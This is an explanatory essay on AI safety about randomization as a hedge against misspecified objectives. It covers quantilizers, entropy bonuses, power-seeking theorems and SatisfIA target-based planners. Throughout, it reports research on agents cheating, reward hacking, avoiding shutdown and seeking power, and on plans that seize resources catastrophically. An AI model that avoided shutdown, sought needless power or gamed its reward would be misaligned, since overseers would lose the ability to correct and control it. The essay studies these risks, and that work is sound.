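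They used 900 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful answer, in tests where simulated users sought dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. This is crude, but a test that only counted failures might have found none. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single prompt produced one often.

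In other tests, they gave a model 100,000 background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on the harder questions where no instruction in the test set had pushed the probability above one half. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not predict what an agent does in open-ended work. The method also assumes that deployment brings more prompts of the same kind as those tested, which isn't true when users change their approach or find new uses for a model.

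In one of these cases, randomness creates the danger. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, sampling 100 answers carries a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, while a model that always gave its most likely answer would never produce it. Randomizing therefore adds risk when a system's usual behavior is safe and its rare behavior isn't, though it helps when the top choice is the flawed one, as in the chess test.

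Failures also vary widely in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 79% of them as negligible or minor, but 121, or 3.4%, as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so 3.4% is not the rate of such failures per use. The spread still suggests that a long run of small failures is a poor guide to how bad the worst one will be.

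Agents that share their work don't make independent draws. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each of 256 agents independently had a 2% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 99.4% of networks, and its neighbors might then copy it. The formula for independent draws can estimate how likely cheating is to start, but not how far it will spread.

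### When the caps multiply

Quantilizing a whole plan once keeps its density ratio within $1/q$, but quantilizing each of $T$ steps separately lets the ratio reach $(1/q)^T$.

Suppose a trader sells heavily on 5% of days, each day independently of the others, and the proxy score rises with each day of heavy selling. One such day does little harm, but ten in a row cause a market crash. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each day's action separately sells heavily on half of days.

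| Method over ten days | Average days of heavy selling | Chance of ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the trader | 0.5 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Quantilize the whole ten-day plan, $q=0.1$ | 2.0 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| Quantilize each day, $q=0.1$ | 5.0 | 1 in 1,024 |

If each day of heavy selling did one unit of harm, choosing day by day would multiply the expected harm by ten, as the bound for a single decision allows. But the crash depends on a combination of days, so its probability rises by a factor of ten billion. Taylor's analysis of repeated games therefore requires that the games be independent and that both score and harm add up across them. It doesn't apply if harm comes from a pattern of choices that are harmless one at a time.

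Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 steps with independent scores, each with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing from the top tenth of actions at every step adds about 175 points on average, while choosing from the top tenth of whole plans adds only about 17.5. Designers could also divide the allowance among the steps. To hold the total ratio to 10, a system could choose from the top 79% of actions at each of ten steps, or the top 98% at each of 100, which is close to plain imitation.

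### Limiting where the agent goes

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* and related work, Kosoy (2018) develops quantilal control, which applies the cap to how often an agent visits each state instead of to each action. The agent knows how its environment works and the reward $R(s)$ for each state $s$, but each state may also carry an unknown penalty. The agent's designers trust a reference policy $\sigma$, such as what a person would do, to keep the expected penalty at or below 1.

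Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the chance of finding the agent in state $s$ at a random time, with earlier times usually counting for more. As with single actions, the worst case puts the whole penalty where the density ratio is highest, so the agent maximizes

$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the penalty matters. With $\eta=0.02$, for example, the agent lets its highest ratio rise from 10 to 11 only if this adds at least 0.02 to its average reward. If $\eta$ is the proxy's average overestimate under the reference policy, the value of the whole expression is a lower bound on the true reward.

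In the trading example, the crash can be a state of its own. The penalty depends only on the agent's highest ratio, so a small rise in the chance of a crash may leave it unchanged. But choosing day by day would make the crash about ten billion times as likely as it is under the trader, and the penalty would grow to match. Small increases at each step therefore can't compound into a large one without raising the penalty.

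The best policy depends only on the current state and the time, or on the state alone if the weight on later times shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize. Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact solution in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In principle, cautious planning is therefore not much harder than ordinary planning.

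The assumptions are demanding, though. The number of states must be finite, the agent must already know how its actions lead from one state to another, and penalties must attach to states and add up over time. A state that records only today's market price can't represent ten straight days of heavy selling. Designers would have to add a counter to the state, which requires knowing that such runs matter. They could record the entire history instead, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with time.

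### Are most successful plans dangerous?

Limits on compounding don't help much if dangerous plans are common to begin with. In MIRI's April 2023 essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger considers a plan drawn at random from every plan anyone could write down, weighted by length. We know only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

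Bensinger reasons that a task this hard usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and people are both a source of resources and a possible threat. These steps help with almost any difficult goal, so a plan can be dangerous without malice. He claims that the vast majority of successful plans are dangerous, though not all.

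The argument depends on how much the dangerous steps improve a plan's odds of success. Suppose 1% of all plans seize resources on a dangerous scale. If the goal is easy, 60% of those plans might succeed, compared with 50% of the rest, and dangerous plans would make up only 1.2% of the successful ones. If the goal is very hard, 10% of the dangerous plans might succeed but only one in 100,000 of the others, and dangerous plans would make up 99% of the successful ones.

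This is consistent with the quantilizer's guarantee. About one plan in 1,000 achieves the hard goal, so drawing only from successful plans is like using a $q$ of about 0.001. The guarantee then caps the risk at about 1,000 times its original level, which leaves ample room for it to rise from 1% to 99%. An ambitious target can exclude most of the safe plans, however gently the system chooses among those that remain.

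These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real shares, which depend on the base distribution. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objects to treating training as a random draw from every neural network that performs well, because the usual training method favors simple ones. Bensinger expects current methods to produce plans closer to random ones than to those of brilliant people, and argues that training on human data won't prevent this at very high levels of ability. This argument seems strong against drawing evenly from everything that works, but weaker against drawing from real human plans for a task people can already do.

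### Counting the ways to survive

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a related result about agents that don't maximize. It uses the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can go left and die at once or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The following table compares the chances of surviving and dying under each assignment.

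| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Equal chances | Death likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Softmax at temperature 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Draw evenly from the best two | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Draw evenly from all three | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

The average is the same in every row because two of the three outcomes require survival and none of the rules favors an outcome for anything other than its utility. Randomizing changes how the agent responds to a particular assignment, but on average it doesn't make the agent less likely to choose an outcome from the larger group.

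Turner and Tadepalli prove this tendency for any rule that depends only on expected utilities. If one group of outcomes contains $n$ copies of another group, at least $n$ times as many assignments favor the larger group as favor the smaller. They treat softmax, best-of-k selection, satisficing and quantilization with a uniform base as special cases. An agent can usually reach more outcomes if it stays switched on and keeps its resources, so they conclude that agents using these rules tend to seek power.

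This is compatible with the finding by Marklund and colleagues that random behavior is safe, because the agent is drawing something different. Turner and Tadepalli contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a random destination. A capable agent that picks a random distant outcome must first gain the ability to reach it. A random draw among plans that achieve an ambitious goal is much more like picking a random destination.

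The theorem doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe. It gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the utilities, but designers choose objectives for a reason. The result for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, so it doesn't apply to one that copies human behavior. Having more options is not harmful in itself. For example, people would want many machines to avoid being destroyed by accident.

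### Filter, then draw

Jobst Heitzig, who leads the SatisfIA project, concedes that unsafe ways to meet a goal may be too common for a uniform random draw to avoid, although he helped write the paper claiming that a random adequate action is unlikely to be especially harmful. He also notes that comparing whole policies quickly becomes impractical when a task has many steps. He proposes using the freedom a modest goal leaves to choose among adequate plans by explicit safety criteria, such as how much power the agent would gain.

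The 2022 theorem covers every rule based on expected utility and doesn't assume an even draw. Heitzig doubted that Turner had proved the result for every such rule, and suspected that the argument needed an even draw. He is right that the theorem doesn't apply to his own approach, because a rule that also measures an agent's power depends on more than expected utilities. This doesn't show whether the criteria recognize danger.

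A critic of the project objected that even a limited goal can put a system in conflict with people. An agent whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips might still disable anyone likely to stop it. Heitzig replied that a system should refuse a task like that, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. Much of the safety then depends on the people and rules that decide which plans can be drawn, rather than on the random draw itself.

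The value of such a filter depends on how common danger is beforehand. Let $d$ be the dangerous share of the acceptable set, $c$ the fraction of dangerous plans that the filter catches, and $f$ the fraction of safe plans that it wrongly rejects. Among the plans that pass, the dangerous share is

$$\frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c)+(1-d)(1-f)}.$$

With a filter that catches 99% of dangerous plans and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones, the results are as follows.

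| Dangerous share before filtering | Dangerous share after filtering | Chance of at least one in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 99% | 52% | Almost 100% |

A good filter makes modest tasks quite safe. But if Bensinger is right about ambitious goals, the first draw for such a goal is slightly more likely than not to be catastrophic, even with the same filter.

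Randomizing helps developers estimate how many dangerous plans the filter will catch. They can test it on plans drawn from the same distribution, and the rate they measure should hold for later draws. It may not hold for a system that searches for plans that pass, because the search will tend to find dangerous plans the filter misses. The filter should also keep rejected plans from other agents. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

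### Fewer draws and smaller stakes

A system can also draw a plan once and reuse it. Suppose one of 100 acceptable plans is an exploit and the system has 100 similar tasks. Drawing a new plan for each task gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster, while reusing a single plan gives a 1% chance. The expected number of disasters is one in both cases, because a reused exploit causes a disaster on all 100 tasks. But if the first disaster is irreversible, or if people would stop the system after seeing it, reuse is much safer.

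Reusing a plan also has risks. Someone who learns the plan can prepare for it, and a plan that worked yesterday may be dangerous when conditions change. If 100 separate systems act at once on the same plan, they all fail together 1% of the time. Society might cope with one failed power station but not with 100. If so, separate draws are better, even though they make at least one failure more likely.

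The remaining option is to limit what any single draw can do. A trading system might have a small account and a fixed limit on daily sales, and a coding agent might work on a copy that people can restore. If no draw can do more than 5 units of harm, the toy case's 1% risk means an expected loss of at most 5 units over 100 draws, though at least one failure remains likely. The limit must also cover totals, since small losses and small gains in access can build up over thousands of draws. Such limits suit routine work better than ambitious projects, which often need the wide access that makes a bad draw dangerous.

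## Does the entropy bonus become another thing to maximize?

For a single decision, an entropy bonus only makes the agent's choice more random. Over many decisions, it also gives the agent a reason to reach and stay in situations where it can act randomly. The agent may then put off finishing its task or avoid shutdown. A KL penalty to a uniform policy removes this incentive but can create the opposite one. Designers can prevent both incentives by leaving entropy out of the agent's long-run values.

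### Eight steps in a room

In a single decision, the highest achievable sum of score and bonus is $\alpha\log\sum_a e^{S(a)/\alpha}$. Over many steps, an action's score becomes its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The value $V(s)$ of a state is therefore

$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and a lower $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight.

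Suppose all $n$ actions in a state give zero reward and lead to states of the same value $V'$. The sum then has $n$ equal terms, so $V(s) = \alpha\log n + \gamma V'$. The agent gains $\alpha\log n$ just from having $n$ equivalent actions. This gain raises the value of the states that lead to $s$, so the agent has a reason to steer toward $s$.

Suppose an agent can either finish its task now for a reward of 10, which ends the episode, or enter a room for a fixed number of steps, where each step offers four equivalent actions and no reward. At temperature 1 and without discounting, each step in the room adds an entropy bonus of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

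| Steps in the room | Value of staying | Chance that the agent finishes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 99.98% |
| 7 | 9.7 | 57% |
| 8 | 11.1 | 25% |
| 10 | 13.9 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 27.7 | 2 in 100 million |

Staying is worth more than finishing at eight steps or more. The right-hand column comes from counting paths. There are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ ways to spend eight steps in the room, each with a weight of 1, and one way to finish, with a weight of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. Extra paths make staying more likely, just as extra entries in a list of actions made the delivery drone more likely.

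Lowering the temperature only delays the point at which staying becomes worth more than finishing, to 73 steps at temperature 0.1 and 722 steps at 0.01. Discounting can remove this crossover if the temperature is low enough. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying forever is worth about 139 at temperature 1, but less than 10 at any temperature below about 0.07. To choose a safe temperature this way, the designer must know how much finishing is worth and how many options the agent will have.

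Continuous actions complicate this because their entropy depends on the units and can be negative. At temperature 1, an agent that steers uniformly over a quarter turn receives an entropy bonus of 4.50 for each extra step if its software measures angles in degrees, but −1.39 if it measures them in full turns. Changing the units adds a constant to the entropy of each step, which is harmless only if every policy runs for the same number of steps.

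### When finishing means shutdown

An agent that people have switched off has only one "action", which is to stay off. Its entropy is zero from then on, so it loses all the entropy bonuses it could still have received. In the room with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a temperature of 1, that loss is about 139. The agent would also gain from having more options. Sixteen equivalent actions per step give twice the bonus of four, so it has a reason to seek extra tools or access even if the task doesn't need them. Turner and Tadepalli's result about power-seeking concerns most ways of shuffling an agent's utilities, but here the designers have written a preference for more options into the objective.

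*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) studies this incentive in isolation. Its agents get no reward for food, survival or any task. They maximize only the variety of their future paths, measured by the entropy of their actions and, in some experiments, of the outcomes. The agents avoid death because it leaves them only one action forever, and the researchers say the theory includes "a survival instinct". *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the idea as reversing the usual picture, so that reward is a means of continuing to live.

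In one simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a mouse must eat to keep moving while a cat chases it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled the obstacle about equally often in each direction, whereas an agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with soft actor-critic, the common entropy-bonus algorithm, and set the task reward to zero. The robot learned to keep its balance and walk. When it had limited energy and started far from food, it went straight to the food.

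These agents stopped behaving randomly when their survival was at stake. In a world of four rooms with food in the corners, an agent low on energy headed for the food with almost no variation. It gave up entropy now to have more later. A hedge against a wrong objective requires the agent to randomize at its most important decisions, and an entropy bonus doesn't ensure that it will.

The simulations are an extreme case because entropy is the only objective in them. A task reward and a low temperature would weaken the effect. Any positive per-step reward, not just an entropy bonus, would also give an agent a reason to keep operating. But designers who add an entropy bonus for safety or exploration may not realize that it also rewards the agent for continuing to operate.

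### The same sum as a warning

Dima and colleagues use almost the same recursion to measure danger. They define the *disordering potential* $D$ of a state as the entropy of the future that would follow if the agent tried to make events as unpredictable as possible:

$$D(s) = \log\sum_a e^{D(s,a)}, \qquad D(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[-\log P(s'\,|\,s,a) + D(s')\right].$$

Here $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $D$ is zero once the episode has ended. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' agents maximize this value when actions and outcomes have equal weight and there is no discounting. Dima and colleagues want an agent to avoid states where it could cause great disorder, whether through an internal failure or on purpose. They loosely relate the measure to power-seeking.

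In the room example, eight more steps have a disordering potential of 11.1 if the actions have predictable effects, and finishing has a potential of zero. An agent that maximizes path entropy gives staying 65,536 times the weight of finishing. Dima and colleagues' proposed rule makes an action less likely as its disordering potential rises, so it would reverse that ratio if disordering potential were the only criterion and had a weight of 1.

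Disordering potential is an imperfect measure of danger. The recursion counts different actions separately even when they have the same effect, so listing an action twice raises the disordering potential. It also counts unpredictability from other people or animals. In one experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When the agent valued unpredictable outcomes as much as variety in its own actions, it left the fence open almost all the time. An agent that minimized disordering potential would have a reason to keep the fence shut. This is one argument for Dima and colleagues' advice not to optimize such criteria fully.

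### A robot doing the splits

The room problem also appears in ordinary training. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, trained agents on a chain of five positions. An agent lost 0.05 in reward per step until it reached the far end, which ended the episode. At a temperature of 0.2, random behavior earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained about 0.09 net for each step it delayed. With the temperature fixed, the agent made hardly any progress toward reaching the end within the 50 steps allowed.

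Yu and colleagues compared the standard agent with two modified agents. One kept the randomness in its choice of action but left entropy out of its long-run values. The other subtracted a running average from the entropy bonus, so the bonus averaged about zero. Both learned to reach the end. When they changed the task so that the episode continued after the agent reached the end, all three did equally well. This suggests that the standard agent failed because ending the episode cut off its bonus, not because it was too random to find the end.

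In a less artificial task, a two-legged robot earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 points if it fell. After about a million training steps, an agent with the standard bonus began doing the splits and staying in place until time ran out. It was still doing this at two million steps, although the algorithm had reduced the bonus to almost nothing by then. The penalty for falling may have contributed, since a robot doing the splits can't fall. But the modified agents faced the same penalty and soon stopped doing the splits.

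Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with a safety constraint that they could violate only once in 2,000 steps on average. On two object-pushing tasks, the agent with the standard bonus still exceeded this limit at the end of training, while both modified agents met it. Yu and colleagues attribute this to changes in the size of the bonus, which make long-run values harder to learn. On four common locomotion tasks, the three agents performed about equally well. Three of those tasks end when the robot loses its posture, so a preference for longer episodes probably helps there.

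### Avoiding the good state

An agent with an entropy bonus can also give up reward without gaining any extra time. In a small example, Zhang and colleagues give the agent a choice between two states. In the good state, one tenth of the range of actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. An agent that can act precisely should choose the good state.

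At temperature 1, the good state has a value of −0.60 and the bad state −0.30, including future entropy. The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act completely at random there without making things worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on the problem, almost every run ended in the bad state. PPO, a standard algorithm they used without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the good state.

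They also prove that they can add such a trap at any state of any decision problem. They insert intermediate states where some actions continue as before and others lead to a dead end. By adjusting the size of the two groups of actions and the reward at the dead end, they can make the best policy under the entropy bonus choose any distribution of actions. A policy that maximizes reward alone is unaffected, because it always continues. More training wouldn't help, since the bad choice is optimal under the objective with the bonus. The theorem doesn't establish how common these traps are in practice.

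Similar failures occurred when Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic to steer a fast vehicle and fly a quadrotor along a path. At critical moments, value estimates that included entropy favored actions that took the machine further off course, while estimates from the same experience without entropy favored the right correction. When the algorithm switched to the estimates without entropy wherever the two differed greatly, it mostly corrected these mistakes. The distortion can also be useful, as in a simulated hopping task where it led the robot to try a risky forward lean that later brought higher rewards.

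### A penalty instead of a bonus

Designers can replace the bonus with a KL penalty to a uniform policy. If a state offers $n(s)$ actions and $u$ is the uniform policy over them, then

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,u) = H(\pi) - \log n(s).$$

The two terms differ by $\log n(s)$ at every step. For a single decision this constant makes no difference, but over many steps its total depends on which states the agent visits and how long it keeps running. With the penalty, a uniformly random agent in the room earns $1.39 - 1.39 = 0$ per step, so eight steps earn nothing and finishing for 10 is better. In the recursion, the penalty replaces the sum over actions with an average, so a state's value can never exceed the largest reward the agent could actually earn from there.

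In their preprint, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) tested an agent with this penalty and no task reward. It acted uniformly at random everywhere and died quickly, because it was indifferent between living and dying. They call the penalty "self-defeating" because they want agents that seek variety. The same indifference is an advantage for a designer who wants a machine to accept shutdown.

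The advantage of staying on over shutting down depends on how the software handles the off state. If it keeps comparing the agent with a four-action policy after shutdown, the penalty is 1.39 for every step spent off, and staying on has the same advantage as it had with the bonus.

The penalty also creates a bias of its own. It favors situations where the reference policy needs little correction, and it can make an agent stop useful work. Suppose a machine has four actions at each step, of which one earns 1 and the others lose 2. A worker that always chose correctly would earn 1 per step. At temperature 1, the best policy under the penalty chooses correctly 87% of the time, and the value of each step is

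$$\log\left(\tfrac14 e^{1}+\tfrac34 e^{-2}\right) \approx -0.25.$$

Without an entropy bonus, the agent would prefer shutdown because it is worth 0. The bonus would make each step worth 1.14, so the agent would prefer to keep running.

With a non-uniform reference policy, the agent can look for situations where that policy already does what the agent wants. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment did this by starting a run of empty messages, which the reference model then predicted would continue.

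The penalty also doesn't solve the problem of the good and bad states. Both states offer the same range of actions, so the penalty lowers their values equally and the bad state still ranks higher.

### A target, a draw or a quantilizer

Many versions of soft actor-critic adjust the temperature to reach a target entropy. In principle, this turns the bonus into a constraint, and the agent gains nothing by exceeding the target. But during training the temperature still sets how much entropy counts relative to reward, and the usual algorithm still adds the full bonus to long-run values. On the five-position chain, Yu and colleagues' agent with an adjustable temperature eventually learned to reach the end, but more slowly than the modified agents. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, automatic adjustment helped on some of the difficult control tasks but never matched PPO on them.

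A target for average entropy is also a poor hedge. For example, an agent could take nine harmless steps with four equally likely actions and then choose an exploit with certainty. Its average entropy would be 1.25 nats per step, above a target of 0.5. Designers could instead require some entropy at every decision, but they would have to exempt the off state, where only one action exists, and accept mistakes in tasks that need precision.

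Another option is to randomize only when the agent draws an action and to calculate long-run values from the task reward alone. Yu and colleagues' agent without entropy in its long-run values does this. In the room example, staying is then worth 0 and finishing 10, so the agent almost always finishes. The values should still average over the agent's own random behavior. Otherwise, it might plan a route along a cliff edge without accounting for the risk that a random step takes it over.

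Removing future entropy from the objective may only slightly reduce the robustness that people attribute to entropy bonuses. On a navigation task with an obstacle that appeared only after training, Yu and colleagues' modified agent scored 9.68 and the standard one scored 9.46, but this is only one simple task. The theorem that links an entropy bonus to worst-case rewards over many steps also no longer applies, because it requires future entropy in the objective.

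A different incentive remains. Suppose the agent will later choose between an action that scores 1 and one that scores 0, and it can first install a device that always picks the higher-scoring one. At temperature 1, the choice and the eight idle steps in the room have the following values:

| Method | Eight idle steps | Random choice | Choice made by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 11.1 | 1.31 | 1 |
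| Bonus measured from a target of 0.5 per step | 7.1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| KL penalty to a uniform policy | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Randomness only in the draw | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |

With the bonus, the agent prefers to keep its randomness, even when the designer subtracts a target from the bonus. With either of the other methods, the agent would gain by installing the device. A simple program has no way to do this, but a capable agent might hand its decisions to another program that always takes the top-scoring action. Exploits of the proxy would then be as dangerous as before.

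Quantilizing whole plans by task score alone does not reward entropy, because the score does not include it. It can still produce the same behavior if the base distribution is uniform over plans. In the eight-step example, 65,536 plans stay in the room and one finishes, so a 0.1-quantilizer would finish only about 0.015% of the time. A bigger room would allow even more plans that stay. If the base distribution came from people who finish immediately half the time, the quantilizer would always finish.

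The quantilizer is also less likely than a maximizer to escape its own randomness. A plan to install the device might score well, but the quantilizer can't choose it more than ten times as often as people do. As before, this limit holds only if the quantilizer draws a whole plan once instead of quantilizing each step.

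## How do planners with targets use randomness?

The planners of the SatisfIA project use randomness for two purposes. They choose randomly between two actions when neither alone would bring the expected total to its target, and they draw candidate actions partly at random in case their measures of safety are wrong. Only the second use is a hedge, since the first serves just to meet the target and can make a harmful action very likely.

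### An ice age or a runaway greenhouse

SatisfIA, which Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops planners that pursue aspirations, or targets. For example, a climate-managing system might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. A target differs from a minimum because an agent that must buy exactly ten apples would fail by buying more, while an agent that must buy at least ten could buy every apple in the shop.

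A planner can meet almost any target in a way that nobody would want. If $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve according to its world model, it can reach any expected total $E$ between them by maximizing with probability $(E-V_{\min})/(V_{\max}-V_{\min})$ and minimizing otherwise. Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, warns that an agent using this method to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, which would give exactly the right temperature on average across the two outcomes.

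### Landing on the target

Heitzig's algorithm looks for less extreme actions. For each action $a$, the planner first works out the range of expected totals that it could still reach after taking $a$. It then repeats these steps:

1. Give each action its own target $E(a)$. This is the current target $E$ if it lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
2. Pick an under-achieving action $a^-$, with $E(a^-) \le E$, and an over-achieving action $a^+$, with $E(a^+) \ge E$.
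3. Take $a^+$ with the probability below, and otherwise take $a^-$:

$$p = \frac{E-E(a^-)}{E(a^+)-E(a^-)}.$$

4. Observe the new situation and set a target for the rest of the task. If $E(a)$ was a quarter of the way up the action's range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the range that is now achievable.

If both actions have the same target, any probability works, and the algorithm uses one half.

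In Heitzig's example, an agent at home wants 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Walking can therefore yield an average of 3 to 6 apples, taking the bus 2 to 4, and staying at home 0.

If the agent picks staying and walking as its two candidates, their targets are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6. If it walks, it buys one pack. If it picks staying and the bus, the bus alone can meet the target, so the agent always takes it. Because 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the agent's new target at the market is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise.

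| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 58% | 0% | 42% | 2.5 | 2.96 |
| Mix staying and walking | 17% | 83% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| Take the bus | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.5 | 2.06 |

Heitzig proves that the expected total equals the target whenever the world model is correct and the target is achievable. The proof works backward from the end of the task. The mixing probability makes the two actions' targets average to $E$, and keeping the same relative position in every possible next situation preserves that average. The guarantee covers only the average of the quantity the planner measures, so it would also hold for an agent that stole the apples.

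The mixing doesn't protect against a wrong objective. The agent walks five times in six because of where the ranges lie, not because anyone doubts that walking is safe. If walking did some harm that the planner didn't measure, the agent would still walk just as often. A quantilizer caps how far it can raise an action's probability, but this algorithm has no such cap.

It can also lead the agent back to extreme behavior. If the planner moves an action's target to the end of its range and the agent takes that action, the agent must maximize or minimize for the rest of the task. In the example, an agent that walks must then buy as few apples as possible. Heitzig suggests defining the ranges by two policies that are more moderate than the maximizing and minimizing ones. The planner could also give every action a target at the same relative position in its range, but that makes the total more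 variable. An agent that wanted one apple and could buy at most one on each of two days would toss a coin each day, and half the time it would end up with none or two.

### More room to choose

The algorithm doesn't specify how the planner picks its two candidates, so safety criteria can guide the choice. A target range leaves more room for these criteria than a single number does. If a household wants 19 to 23 apples, the planner can mix actions according to the midpoints of their ranges, and the expected total will still fall within the target. The SatisfIA team reasons that hitting an exact number requires an unusually precise policy, which might also be unusual in other, dangerous ways.

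Dima and colleagues extend the method to several totals at once, such as apples, oranges and money. Their planner freely chooses one of the available actions and adds other actions to counteract its effect on the totals. It gives the free choice as much probability as the target allows. With only one total, one counteracting action is enough.

### Fourteen apples in a week

The team gives another example of how badly a planner can use this freedom. An agent has a week to come home with 14 apples, and each day it can harvest or eat up to six. The obvious moderate plan is to harvest two a day, but the team tried having the agent choose each day's action by strictly minimizing one of three plausible measures of extremity.

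One measure is the distance between the agent's target and the middle of the range that an action leaves open. Keeping this distance small should preserve room to adjust in both directions. Another is the size of the day's change in the number of apples, and the third is the sum of the first two.

| What the agent minimizes | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Distance from the middle of the range | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
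| Size of the day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more apple on a later day |

Under all three rules, the agent delivers 14 apples but harvests the maximum on at least one day. The two separate measures express a similar idea of moderation but produce opposite schedules. The team attributes this to each measure covering only the next step, and proposes measures that account for later actions, such as disordering potential or the distance between the final state and the initial one. One simple measure of this kind, the sum of the squared daily harvests over the week, would fix the example because it is smallest at two apples a day.

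A planner could also try to make the total as predictable as possible. It would then prefer any action that can meet the target on its own, without being mixed with others. The team objects that few actions may qualify, especially near the end of a task, so the planner could have few options left to choose among on safety grounds.

### Drawing by safety loss

The team concludes that a planner shouldn't strictly minimize any such measure, even a carefully combined one. Designers may have forgotten some aspect of safety, in which case the combined measure is just another misspecified objective. The planner should instead draw each candidate with a probability that falls exponentially with its *safety loss* $L(a)$, a number that is higher for actions that seem more dangerous:

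$$P(a) \propto e^{-L(a)/\alpha}.$$

This rule, called *softmin*, is the earlier softmax policy with the sign reversed, and $\alpha$ is again the temperature. The planner draws its two candidates separately, one from the under-achieving actions and one from the over-achieving actions.

If designers don't know what temperature to use, they can set it from the spread of the losses:

$$\alpha = \frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{\eta}.$$

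The safest-looking action is then always $e^\eta$ times as likely as the most dangerous-looking one, or about 7.4 times as likely at $\eta = 2$. As with softmax on capped scores, this also limits any action's probability, at this setting to about 7.4 times its chance in a uniform draw.

In the apple example, this rule reduces the influence of a flawed loss but doesn't make the agent's behavior sensible. Suppose the loss is the distance from the middle of the range. An agent that strictly minimizes it always harvests six apples on the first day. With softmin at $\eta = 2$, the agent harvests six only 15% of the time, but it also has a 23% chance of eating apples that day, which takes it further from its goal.

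The temperature rule also doesn't account for how dangerous the worst action is. Suppose 99 actions have losses between 0 and 1, and one has a loss of 1,000. The temperature is then 500, so the 99 actions are almost equally likely, and the worst one is about a seventh as likely as each of them. Raising its loss to a million would hardly change its probability.

### Filter or add up

Designers who have several safety criteria can add them into one weighted loss, but this allows unlimited trade-offs. An action that does terribly on one criterion can make up for it by doing well on others. It also requires designers to put all the criteria on a common scale. The team suggests a formula borrowed from economics that limits the trade-offs. With each loss $L_i$ scaled to between 0 and 1 and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the combined loss is

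$$L = 1-\left(\sum_i w_i\,(1-L_i)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

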